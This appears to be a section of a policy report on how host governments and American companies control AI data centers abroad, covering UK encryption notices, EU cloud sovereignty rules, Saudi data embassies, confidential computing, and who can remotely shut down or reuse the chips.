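The United Kingdom has a more formal way to make a company change its technology. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give an operator a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. This can include the ability to remove encryption the operator has applied. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the operator may not disclose it without permission. The police and intelligence agencies still need a warrant to obtain anyone's data.

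Early in 2025 the government gave Apple such a notice over iCloud, its online storage service. Apple offered an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys only on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read the files even if it receives a valid warrant. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature for British users. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, interprets the withdrawal as a way of complying.

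Withdrawing the feature did not end the dispute. The law can apply to companies and systems outside the UK, and American officials objected that the notice would expose Americans' data. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the notice. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September.

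Apple had challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second one in July 2026, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). The British government wanted to keep even the existence of a notice secret. Two American lawmakers wrote to the tribunal that Apple had needed British permission to discuss the matter in detail with the US government. Britain let the company brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress.

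On November 19, 2026, the tribunal ruled against the government on secrecy and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. It did not decide whether the notice was lawful. Carmichael and colleagues expect the two sides to agree on a timetable for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to Martin, the government responded that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

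Britain got Apple, a California company, to weaken a product, but British users lost the feature altogether. As far as the public knows, Apple did not build a backdoor for British investigators. A company with a less profitable British business might have chosen to leave the country.

The act's definition of an operator is probably broad enough to cover an American company that stores chatbot conversations or customers' files in a British data center. A British notice could stop that company from letting customers hold their own encryption keys, which would remove its main protection against American data demands. The notice would have less effect if customers encrypted their files with separate software before uploading them, because the operator would not have applied that encryption.

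### AI laws

The EU's AI Act applies mostly according to where a model is offered, not where the chips are. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand information, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market.

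Most of these duties depend on where a model is sold rather than where it is trained. They would apply to an American company that trained a model in Texas and sold it in Germany, but not if it trained the model in Frankfurt and sold it only in the United States. Hosting a data center therefore gives a European government little extra authority over the models that tenants train there. A company that only rents out GPUs is generally not the developer, so the duties fall on its tenant.

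The operator can still come under the act for its own software. According to A&O Shearman, an operator that uses AI to control the cooling or predict equipment failures counts as a "deployer" of that system, which the act may classify as high-risk.

Regulators can stop an AI service quickly, as Italy showed before the AI Act existed. On March 30, 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day, though its servers elsewhere kept running. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training.

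South Korea's broad AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in the country. Korean officials can question and fine the representative even when the company has no data center there.

### Taxes

A government can make a data center less profitable by taxing the electricity it uses. Sweden introduced a tax break for data centers in 2017 and abolished it in July 2023, which raised the tax in most of the country from 0.006 to 0.392 kronor per kilowatt-hour. A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so the change would cost it about 338 million kronor a year, or a little over $30 million.

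That tax bill is fairly small for an AI data center, though it would be large for a warehouse. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the same 100 megawatts would power 50,000 AI chips, costing $1.5 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. The owner is unlikely to abandon them over an annual tax of about 2% of their price. But it may well build its next data center elsewhere, so raising taxes puts future investment at more risk than existing capacity.

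Washington may also object. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax hours before the first payments were due. A general electricity tax is easier to defend because it does not single out American companies.

### Whether a host can direct the chips

To make a data center do particular work, someone has to log in and schedule that work. Planning officers and grid companies can't do this. The host country has to get the operator's help or take over the system, and few laws provide for either.

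Since 2023, France's Defense Code has let the government requisition services as well as goods from any company when a threat endangers activities essential to the nation. The wording is broad enough to include computing power. During a pandemic or a war, France could probably order an American company operating a data center near Paris to run calculations for a hospital or the army before serving paying customers. Unlike a seizure, such a requisition would leave the chips with their owner. No government appears to have used this kind of power over an AI data center.

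Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers data centers and gives the government unusually direct powers during a serious cyberattack. A minister can order the operator to take specific actions. If the operator can't or won't deal with the attack, the minister can send in the country's cyber intelligence agency to work on the computers, provided the prime minister and the defense minister agree. These powers are for stopping the attack and repairing the damage, so the act would not let Australia train its own model on someone else's GPUs.

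In practice, a government would probably ask a company to cooperate before compelling it. In March 2020, when the pandemic moved office work online, Microsoft announced that it would give emergency services, hospitals and critical government systems priority for new cloud capacity. A company that depends on the host country for permits and contracts has good reason to agree to such a request.

If the company refused to run the host government's program on its chips, the host could fine it, prosecute its local managers or cut off the electricity. These penalties might persuade the company to comply, but they would not by themselves get the program running. The staff who control a hyperscaler's software may be in another country, where the host's police can't reach them, and the American government could forbid them to cooperate.

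A host can gain more influence by bargaining before construction. It might approve the site only if local universities get a share of the computing power, and then enforce that promise under the contract. Once the data center is built, the company can't move it, and Brookings warns that host countries could exploit this dependence in a diplomatic dispute.

### Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies

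Some host countries offer to give up part of their authority to attract foreign data. A "data embassy" is a data center, or a separate part of one, where another country's law applies. Estonia pioneered the idea by keeping backups of government data in Luxembourg, and Monaco followed. Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018, and the UAE has made agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*.

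In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to private companies and their customers. Despite its name, the draft concerns the hosting of data and does not regulate AI. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes three kinds of hub:

| Hub | Who would use it | Whose law would apply | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data | That government's | A treaty-like agreement with Saudi Arabia |
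| Extended | A company with a foreign government's backing | That government's | Agreements with both the government and the company |
| Virtual | Customers of a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | That of the customer's home country, for the customer's data | Saudi approval of the provider |

An extended hub would suit an American hyperscaler best. It would let Amazon, for example, run a data center in Riyadh largely under American law, but the US government would first have to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and guarantee that Amazon followed the rules. Amazon's operations outside the hub would still fall under Saudi law unless the kingdom specifically exempted them, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

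A virtual hub would help the American owner much less. If a German drug company rented servers in one, the Saudi law would give German courts exclusive authority over its files, and Saudi officials would help enforce the courts' orders. The Saudi law would not bind an American judge, so a CLOUD Act warrant would leave the owner with the same legal conflict it would face in Frankfurt.

The draft also keeps several powers for the host. Local authorities could intervene in emergencies, according to Al Tamimi & Company, although Computer Weekly wrote that the law would forbid the Saudi state from intruding. In a virtual hub, local authorities could also act if they reasonably considered that the data might harm the kingdom or another state, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. That exception could matter to an AI company whose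 chatbot answers questions about Saudi politics.

Investors would also have to trust the government not to change the rules. Stephen Beard, who arranges data center deals for the property company Knight Frank, called the proposal "optically a fantastic move" but asked who decides the law in Saudi Arabia. The country has no elected parliament that could block a reversal.

Public consultation on the draft closed on May 14, 2025. The draft was still not in force when CMS reviewed Saudi AI law in 2026, and there has been no report of its adoption since. It would take effect 60 days after the kingdom published a final version, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025). Amazon's new Saudi region will therefore probably open under ordinary Saudi law.

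Even if the draft passes, the Saudi cabinet could end any hub arrangement to protect national security or in response to a breakdown in diplomatic relations with the other country. For virtual hubs, the special rules would normally last another 120 days so that customers could move their data. They could copy most files to another country in that time, but the building and its power supply would stay in Saudi Arabia.

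## European cloud services built to resist US orders

European buyers who want American cloud software but fear American orders can now choose services designed to shield their data from those orders. These services rely on a European subsidiary, a European owner, or an encryption key that the cloud company does not have. A customer can combine the key with either of the other two.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to run a system and make decisions about it. A hospital's files could be beyond the reach of an American court and still become useless to the hospital if the cloud's software stopped working. Most of these services protect better against American courts reaching the files than against the software stopping.

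### Amazon's German companies

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Its accounts and billing are separate from those of AWS's ordinary European regions. A new parent company and three subsidiaries, all incorporated in Germany, run it. According to Amazon's *Built, operated, controlled and secured in Europe*, the subsidiaries own the infrastructure and hold the root certificates, which other computers use to check that they have reached the real service. The chips therefore belong to German companies that Amazon owns.

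Only AWS employees living in the EU control the European Sovereign Cloud's daily operations, including data center access and customer support, TechInformed reports. These employees have administrator rights, so they can change how the system works and who may use it, but AWS says they can't read what a customer's rented machine is processing. PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns* attributes this to the Nitro System, a set of chips and software that separates customers' machines from AWS staff. AWS designs Nitro, so customers have to trust AWS not to change it.

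An American court would send its order to Amazon in the United States, not to Brandenburg. Critics quoted by InfoQ (2026) argue that the separate German companies may make no legal difference, because courts can require a parent to produce data held by its subsidiaries. Amazon stresses that the managers are EU citizens who must obey European law and act in the sovereign cloud's best interest. But the owner of a German limited company can normally give its managing directors binding instructions, and can dismiss them. The directors can refuse an instruction to break the law, and an instruction to hand over personal data could well do so.

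The German structure changes who would have to carry out a US order, though the two countries' laws would still conflict. An engineer in Seattle might be able to copy files from an ordinary region, but here Amazon would have to persuade people in Germany to do it, and they could face German penalties. If they refused, Amazon would have to replace them or explain its failure to an American judge.

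The structure may help more against sanctions. The sanctions forbid American staff from helping a sanctioned customer, and a German company with its own billing and support has a better chance than an ordinary subsidiary of serving that customer without their help. If Karim Khan, the sanctioned prosecutor in The Hague, had used a service like this, its German operator might have been able to keep his account open lawfully. Amazon could still have decided against it to avoid conflict with the US government.

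AWS has also prepared for a break with its American parent. In "exceptional circumstances", authorized staff in the EU would have independent access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain the service, according to TechInformed. They could use it to repair security flaws if updates from the United States stopped. But thousands of engineers elsewhere write and maintain AWS's software, and a much smaller German staff would struggle to replace them. The cloud would probably keep running while its software slowly became outdated. A halt in chip supplies would take even longer to have an effect, because the installed servers would work until they wore out. Replacing them would depend on US export licensing.

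### The opinion from Cologne

Germany's interior ministry asked legal scholars at the University of Cologne whether US authorities could obtain data from a cloud in Germany run by the German subsidiary of a US company. A redacted version of their opinion became public in December 2025 after a freedom of information request, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.

A legal opinion by scholars concluded that US authorities could obtain data held by a European subsidiary as long as its American parent can make it hand the data over. The opinion cites a 1959 decision in which a US appeals court held that a bank controlled its foreign branch's records if any officer could have them sent to the head office for company business. A parent that refused to instruct its subsidiary could face fines or criminal measures. The opinion is not about AWS, but the arrangement it describes closely resembles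 AWS's structure.

Purely European companies are less exposed to US orders, but the scholars do not consider them safe either. They discuss Scrutinizer, a German software company that had no American office and took payment in euros. A US appeals court found that selling its service to 156 American customers over several years was enough for it to be sued in the United States. Such jurisdiction covers only disputes connected with the company's American business, so a French cloud company with a few customers in Boston would not automatically have to produce a French ministry's files.

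The opinion is more cautious about a cloud company that locks itself out of its customers' data by letting only others hold the encryption keys. The scholars think such a company probably does not have to disclose the contents, but they warn that American courts might punish it for failing to preserve evidence. Heise's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* emphasized this warning, making encryption seem less useful than the opinion suggests.

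The warning is also the weakest part of the argument. A company that never had a readable copy has not destroyed one, and it can still preserve the encrypted files if prosecutors ask. Apple has sold American customers storage that it cannot decrypt since 2022. The scholars themselves add, citing Vladeck's *Gutachten zum aktuellen Stand des US-Überwachungsrechts und der Überwachungsbefugnisse* (2021), that the preservation duty probably does not affect non-US persons.

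According to Heise, three German lawyers, Stefan Hessel, Christina Ziegler-Kiefer and Moritz Schneider, argue that German organizations can still use Microsoft 365 lawfully. They say the abstract risk of an American order does not by itself make a provider unreliable under data protection law. They do not contradict the Cologne scholars on American law, and a defense ministry would be unwise to take this risk even if a German company may lawfully accept it.

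The cloud companies respond to the risk of US orders mainly with technology. Amazon points out in *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* that encrypted content is useless without the keys. Microsoft's French legal director, however, acknowledged before the French Senate that the company would have to obey a valid order for data it could produce.

No corporate structure protects against spying that does not need the company's help. The Cologne scholars note that Executive Order 12333 lets American intelligence agencies collect information from foreign servers by exploiting security flaws. European ownership could make this easier if the company had weaker security than Amazon or Microsoft.

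### American software under French owners

France has gone further than Germany in writing ownership into its security rules. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a label called SecNumCloud to cloud services that pass an audit of several hundred requirements. Most concern ordinary security, such as access controls, encryption and background checks. In 2022, ANSSI added protection against laws from outside the EU:

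- The company must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU.
- A shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%.
- The company must store and process customers' data in the EU, and administer the service from there.
- Suppliers from outside the EU must have no technical means of obtaining the data, and the service must be able to operate without them.

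A wholly owned Amazon subsidiary can't meet the second condition, whoever it employs. Microsoft and Google instead license their software to French companies. Bleu, owned by the telephone company Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini, offers Microsoft's Azure cloud and office software. The defense company Thales controls S3NS, which offers Google's cloud, and Google owns a minority stake in it. S3NS obtained the SecNumCloud label in December 2025, while Bleu was still seeking it.

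Bleu and S3NS, not their American suppliers, hold the servers and the administrator rights. Their data centers are in France, on networks separate from those of Microsoft and Google. American engineers write the software, but French staff decide when to install it and who may log in. S3NS staff examine Google's updates in a quarantine area before installing them.

If an American court ordered Google to produce a French ministry's files from S3NS, Google could truthfully reply that it did not have them and could not get them. The court might turn to Thales, which has a large American business, but the Cologne scholars read the law as saying that a US subsidiary alone does not give American courts general power over its foreign parent. The risk is therefore much lower than with AWS.

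The remaining way in is through the software, because a hidden change in an update could send data out and a reviewer might miss it among millions of lines of code. American authorities have no clear power to order such a change. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but it dropped the case after finding another way in. A SecNumCloud audit makes secret access harder, because the network should block unexpected outbound connections.

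Bleu and S3NS are more exposed to a halt in updates than to a US order to hand over data. If the US government forbade Microsoft or Google to supply them, their servers would keep running at first, but newly discovered security flaws would go unpatched. Microsoft has promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use it if a court forces Microsoft to suspend its European services. Bleu's engineers could then repair the most urgent flaws, but they could hardly develop Azure as fast as Microsoft does, and customers might have to move to another service within a year or two.

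French ownership doesn't secure chip supplies either, because new AI servers for Bleu and S3NS fall under the same US export rules as Amazon's. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, has acknowledged that SecNumCloud does not make a cloud company independent of foreign technology. The label certifies only that the data is hard to obtain under foreign law, though many buyers assume it covers more.

### Keys outside the provider's control

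A customer that doesn't want to switch cloud companies can try to keep its encryption keys from its current one. Three common ways of doing this have similar names but give very different protection.

When the cloud company creates and stores the encryption keys, a thief who steals a disk can't read the data, but the company can decrypt it and would have to do so for a valid order. Alternatively, the customer can control the keys but store them in a secure device in the cloud company's data center. The company designs the system so that its staff can't extract the keys, but it still runs the devices.

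In the third, the customer or a European security firm keeps the master key on its own equipment. The cloud company encrypts each file with a separate key, then locks that key with the master key. Whenever a program needs to open the file, the cloud sends the locked key to the outside equipment, which unlocks and returns it. The customer can make the data unreadable by refusing a request, but it also loses the data if it loses the master key.

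External encryption keys do not change who controls the hardware or holds administrator rights. An American company may still own the servers, run the service and be able to close the customer's account. A US order could require it to hand over the encrypted files, along with billing details, login times and other records it needs in readable form. If updates or chips stopped arriving, the keys would help only by letting the customer safely abandon its encrypted files on the old servers after copying them elsewhere.

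The protection also has a gap while a program is running. Once the outside equipment has unlocked a file's key, the cloud's computers have both the key and the readable file in memory. A customer can close this gap only if it uses the cloud just to store backups, which it can encrypt before upload without ever sending the key.

### Why AI needs readable data

This gap matters more for AI than for most uses of the cloud. A language model answers a question by turning the words into numbers and multiplying them by its weights billions of times. A GPU cannot do this usefully with ordinary encrypted numbers, because encryption destroys the patterns the model needs. The prompt, the answer and the weights therefore have to be readable in the chip's memory while the model runs. During training, the training data also has to be readable there for weeks or months.

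Homomorphic encryption lets a cloud provider compute on a customer's data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the customer can open it. The technique is typically thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, which makes it too slow for large language models.

Confidential computing is a more practical answer. It leaves the data readable, but only inside a protected part of the processor that the cloud company's own software can't inspect. Nvidia's H100 was the first widely sold GPU to offer it. A hospital that wanted to run a private model on rented H100s would proceed roughly as follows:

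1. The server starts in a protected mode, which blocks the operator's software from the memory of the hospital's machine and its GPUs.
2. The chips report which software they are running and sign the report with secret keys that their manufacturers built in.
3. The hospital's own key server checks the signatures and compares the software with the version it expects.
4. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection, and the model and patient records become readable inside the protected area.

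An operator that received an American warrant during this work could hand over only encrypted files. In tests on H100s, this protection slowed typical language model queries by less than 10%. Large training runs are harder to protect because thousands of chips constantly exchange data over links that also need protection. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips encrypt the fast connections between GPUs.

With confidential computing, the hospital has to trust fewer companies, but some of them are still American. Nvidia makes the GPU, and Intel or AMD usually makes the main processor. Each company controls the keys used to authenticate its chips' reports. An order forcing a chipmaker to sign false software would be extraordinary, and none is publicly known, but European ownership of the data center would not prevent one.

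Physical access is a more immediate weakness. In October 2025, American researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's main processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD machines and used them to defeat the checks on Nvidia's protected GPUs. The attacker has to open the server, so the customer must still trust whoever works in the building. Confidential computing therefore works well alongside European staff but is a poor substitute for them.

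It also does not protect a customer who uses another company's chatbot in the ordinary way, because that company receives the prompts and may keep them, even if its cloud provider cannot read them.

### The European certification dispute

Since 2019, the EU has tried to replace national labels such as SecNumCloud with a single certificate for cloud security. France wanted the highest level to require European ownership and protection from foreign law, and early drafts did. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries objected that this would exclude the best-known providers for reasons unrelated to technical security. A 2024 draft dropped the ownership requirements. Orange, Airbus and other European companies protested, and the scheme has been stalled since.

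In June 2026 the European Commission addressed the issue in a different law, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. It would require every public body to assess the risks of a cloud service before buying it, and then choose a provider at one of four levels. The conditions below come from an annex to the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and from Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, by the law firm William Fry. The Mondaq article also gives the Commission's working assumptions about demand. The share for level 3 is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

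| Level | Main conditions | Share of public-sector work | Open to American-owned providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and data in the EU | About 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too; safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions | About 20% | Yes, if they can prove the safeguards work |
| 3 | European control; staff with EU citizenship | About 9% | Only if the Commission recognizes the United States |
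| 4 | European control over the software as well | About 1% | No |

AWS's German companies seem designed for something like level 2. The difficult condition at that level requires the provider to show that it has "prevented" foreign access to customer data. AWS could pass if auditors accept external keys and confidential computing as proof, but probably not if they follow the Cologne scholars and ask only whether the parent controls the subsidiary.

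Bleu and S3NS would meet the ownership test at level 3, but the annex would bar companies under foreign control from providing technical support. Microsoft's engineers therefore could not repair Bleu's systems, even if they lived in Paris. Level 4 would exclude both services because no foreign company may control how the software is developed.

The Commission could open level 3 to American companies by recognizing the United States. One condition for recognition is that the country cannot compel providers to degrade or disrupt their services. The Commission would find that hard to certify after the June order that made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology, has conceded that the top levels will be very difficult for American firms while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

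American companies dislike the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) gave the response of the CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the act and that most of those who call it discriminatory are from outside the EU.

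Warso and Irion (2026) make the opposite criticism, which the numbers support better. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, they argue that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. On the Commission's assumptions, about 90% of public-sector work would stay at levels whose requirements American-owned companies may be able to meet. Public buyers could also give at most 15 points out of 120 for value added in the EU.

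The act is still a proposal. On November 11, 2026, members of the European Parliament presented a report on it, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Parliament and the national governments must now agree on a text, and William Fry does not expect adoption before 2027. The draft would let national schemes stand in for an EU cloud security certificate until one exists, so SecNumCloud would remain useful in France.

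### The AI chips in these services

The Commission's annex explicitly excludes hardware from all four levels. A cloud with European owners, staff and software could therefore reach level 4 even if every AI chip in it came from Nvidia. The omission is understandable, since a rule against American chips would leave European clouds with almost none suitable for advanced AI. But it means the highest level would not protect a public body against an American decision to stop selling chips. For software, by contrast, even level 2 requires a written plan for replacing important foreign components if another country restricts them.

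French and German companies can normally buy the best chips without a license, so US law does not currently keep those chips out of these services. Deutsche Telekom, a European company like Orange and Thales, planned a data center in Munich with about 10,000 Blackwell chips.

Scale is a bigger problem than access. AWS, Bleu and S3NS do not publish how many AI chips they run, and none has announced a cluster close in size to those used to train the leading models. AWS plans to invest €7.8 billion in its sovereign cloud by 2040, or about €500 million a year. Even if it spent an average year's budget entirely on AI chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, it would get fewer than 20,000. By comparison, Qatar's national AI company may receive 100,000 by the end of 2028.

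That is enough for most public bodies. A ministry can run a chatbot for its staff on a few dozen GPUs, and a hospital can adapt an existing model on a few hundred. The choice of model matters as much as the choice of cloud. If the ministry uses a closed American model, the developer could withdraw it after another order like the one to Anthropic, no matter who owns the servers. A model with openly published weights would keep running on the same chips, because the ministry would have its own copy.

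## Who can switch the chips off

An American company that runs a data center abroad can stop its chips remotely through software, and the host country can stop them by cutting the power. Restarting them without the company is harder, because the host would need replacement software, people who know the machines and, eventually, spare parts.

### The layers of control

The cloud's control software, called the control plane, assigns customers' jobs to particular chips and checks that each request is authorized. On June 12, 2025, a faulty policy change at Google spread to its cloud regions around the world within seconds and crashed the program that checks requests. Customers had trouble starting or changing anything for hours, though many machines that were already running kept working. A deliberate order from headquarters could spread just as fast, but the company would also have to end the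 jobs already running.

Administrator accounts let engineers change that software and repair servers over the network from anywhere. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that Microsoft used engineers in China to service the Pentagon's computer systems for nearly a decade. Top Pentagon officials said they had not known. A foreign ministry that rents servers in Frankfurt may also not know who maintains them.

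Encryption keys determine whether anyone can read the stored files. The cloud company holds them unless the customer has arranged otherwise.

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip, server or network switch. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs, which reject any version without a valid signature. The operator decides when to install an update, but only Nvidia can issue one. Hyperscalers also fit their servers with their own security chips, which check the firmware each time a server starts.

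The owner needs a network link to use any of these powers from abroad. Part of that link usually runs through local telephone companies and cable stations, and the host government can order them to cut it. Staff on site maintain the cooling, replace failed parts and hold the keys to the building. They can unplug the chips, though they can't easily make them do a particular job.

The table shows who normally holds each layer under the four ownership arrangements. Individual contracts can differ.

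| Layer | US company owns site and chips | US company's chips in a leased building | US company rents a local firm's chips | Local builder, US operators (Stargate UAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control software | US company | US company | Local firm | US operators |
| Administrator accounts | US company | US company | Local firm; the tenant manages its own users | US operators |
| Encryption keys | US company or its customers | US company or its customers | Local firm or the tenant | US operators or their customers |
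| Firmware and drivers | US company, with Nvidia | US company, with Nvidia | Local firm, with Nvidia | Probably US operators, with Nvidia |
| Network inside the site | US company | US company | Local firm | Probably US operators |
| Power equipment and doors | US company | Landlord | Local firm | Local builder |

The largest difference is between renting and the other three arrangements, because a local firm that loses its American tenant can assign the chips to another customer the same day. It may use American software to do so. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's Base Command platform schedules jobs, while separate tools monitor single servers and whole fleets.

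### What the owner can do in the first hour

Suppose relations break down over the leased hall near Abu Dhabi, and the American owner decides to shut it down before the Emirates can take it over. The owner's engineers could start by blocking new jobs at the site and moving customers to another region if they have agreed to it. They would then end the jobs still running. This takes minutes if the control software is working, but a customer partway through a long training run could lose all progress since its last saved copy.

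Next the engineers would revoke the accounts and digital certificates of everyone in the country, including the owner's employees. Emirati police can order even loyal employees to log in, so revoking their access protects them as well as the company.

Engineers disable the encryption keys last, after shutting down the machines. In Amazon's ordinary cloud, disabling a key usually takes effect within seconds, but a server that has already unlocked a disk can keep reading its files until the disk is detached or the machine stops. Amazon waits at least seven days before permanently deleting a key, because a mistake would be irreversible. An owner can set up faster procedures for its own models, and deleting one key is much quicker than overwriting thousands of disks.

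The owner would lose little by erasing its own model weights, since it has copies elsewhere. But the data center may hold the only copy of some customers' files, such as a local hospital's records, and destroying those could harm patients and break the contract and local law. A careful owner would make such files inaccessible but keep the decryption keys, so that it could restore access if the dispute ends.

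All this assumes that the owner acts first. If the Emirates cut the network before the owner sent its commands, jobs could keep running with nobody in America able to stop them. The owner could guard against this by setting the servers to shut down unless a computer outside the country renewed their permission every few hours, but an ordinary cable fault would then shut them down too. In September 2025, damage to cables in the Red Sea slowed Microsoft's cloud traffic through the Middle East for days. A company with paying customers in the Gulf would hesitate to let a cable fault shut down its service, so it would probably allow a long interval between renewals, which would give the host more time before the servers shut down.

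### What the host has left

The host would have the building, the power, the cooling plant, the servers and perhaps most of the local staff, but not a working cloud. Its engineers would start with thousands of locked machines and incomplete records of how they were connected.

Nvidia's servers could still be useful, because the standard driver for its data center GPUs runs without Nvidia's permission, and many laboratories use the chips on networks with no internet connection. A capable national computing center could install open-source scheduling software and run models with published weights. It might have a few hundred servers answering users' questions within weeks, unless the owner's security chips stopped the machines from starting under new software. Rebuilding a cluster of tens of thousands of chips that can train one large model would take much longer, because the network between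 the chips needs careful configuration and constant repair.

Meta's experience suggests how much repair work the chips need. When it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 of them, a rate equivalent to faults in about 9% of the chips a year. Many of these faults clear after a restart. Even if every fault were permanent and the host had no spares, about three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years.

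Age may be a bigger problem than breakdowns. US export rules could bar Nvidia and repair firms from servicing the servers, and firmware updates would stop, leaving known security flaws unfixed. Meanwhile, the host's rivals would be buying newer chips. The seized servers could run a government's chatbots for years, but they would soon be poorly suited to competing with the leading AI companies.

The host would get less from chips that a hyperscaler designed for itself, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, because they depend on servers, networks and software that few outsiders have maintained. An owner that worries about its host might reasonably send more of these chips abroad and fewer Nvidia chips, though customers often ask for Nvidia by name.

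### Connected regions and isolated installations

Most of a hyperscaler's foreign data centers belong to regions that can handle ordinary work by themselves but share some functions with the rest of the cloud. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted websites and banks in several countries. Amazon warned that customers elsewhere might be unable to change their users' permissions, because that function relied on Virginia.

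Some products run on servers in the customer's building but still connect to the vendor. Microsoft's Azure Local normally has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer can't create new ones. A ministry using Azure Local would therefore have some warning before a break with Microsoft affected it, but not enough to replace the system.

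An isolated, or air-gapped, installation has no permanent link to the vendor. Google sells a version of its cloud that never needs to connect to Google or the internet. NATO and the company that runs the German army's computers have both bought it. The customer or a local contractor holds the administrator accounts, and staff bring in updates after checking them. Microsoft sells a disconnected version of Azure Local, and Oracle offers isolated regions.

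In an isolated installation, the vendor's engineers cannot log in to stop a job, and an American order to Google would not turn the machines off. The order could stop updates, spare parts and technical help. It could also matter if a software license expires, so a buyer should check for an expiry date before signing. Amazon's sovereign cloud in Germany falls between the two types, because it normally depends on Amazon but is designed to keep operating if the connection breaks.

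Isolation also creates a risk for the American company. When Google offers its Gemini models on air-gapped systems, it places copies of valuable weights where it can't monitor them. A vendor then has to rely on hardware protections such as confidential computing, its contract and the customer's good faith, so companies may well be slower to offer their newest models this way. An isolated installation is better suited to an army or an intelligence agency, which has its own staff and guards, than to a small business that chose the cloud to avoid hiring engineers.

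### Nvidia's case against a kill switch

Nvidia makes most of the chips, so a kill switch in its hardware could disable them no matter who runs the data center. The company says there is none. It published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, a few days after Chinese regulators questioned it about alleged security risks in its H20 chips. At the time, some American policymakers were also proposing built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely.

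Nvidia argues that hackers would eventually find any off switch built into a chip and that customers would stop trusting American technology. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way in for itself. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia compares building in a hardware switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

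The security argument against building a kill switch into the chip is strong, because the same GPUs run in hospitals and air-traffic systems, and one stolen key might disable them all. Nvidia also has an obvious commercial interest in opposing the switch. It accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, and a hyperscaler's power to end jobs in Abu Dhabi is similar. A switch in the chip would therefore add little at an American-run site as long as the network worked. It would matter at sites run by local firms and after a seizure, which are also the cases where a foreign buyer would fear it most.

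Even without an off switch, Nvidia has some influence through its signed firmware, its repair service and its decisions about who receives the next generation of chips, though none of these stops a working GPU today.

### Checking where the chips are

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced an opt-in monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server reports the condition of its GPUs. Nvidia says the program is read-only and can't change the server's settings, and it has published the code so that customers can check. In a statement to CNBC carried by Vietnam Star, Nvidia also said the software doesn't let anyone disable chips.

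A location check has to establish which chip is responding and how far away it is. To identify the chip, the GPU sends an Nvidia service the same kind of signed report that confidential computing uses. This check is called attestation, and Fleet Intelligence offers it only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older H100s and H200s but can't attest them, and it doesn't support A100s. Many of the chips Microsoft had in the UAE in late 2025 were these older types.

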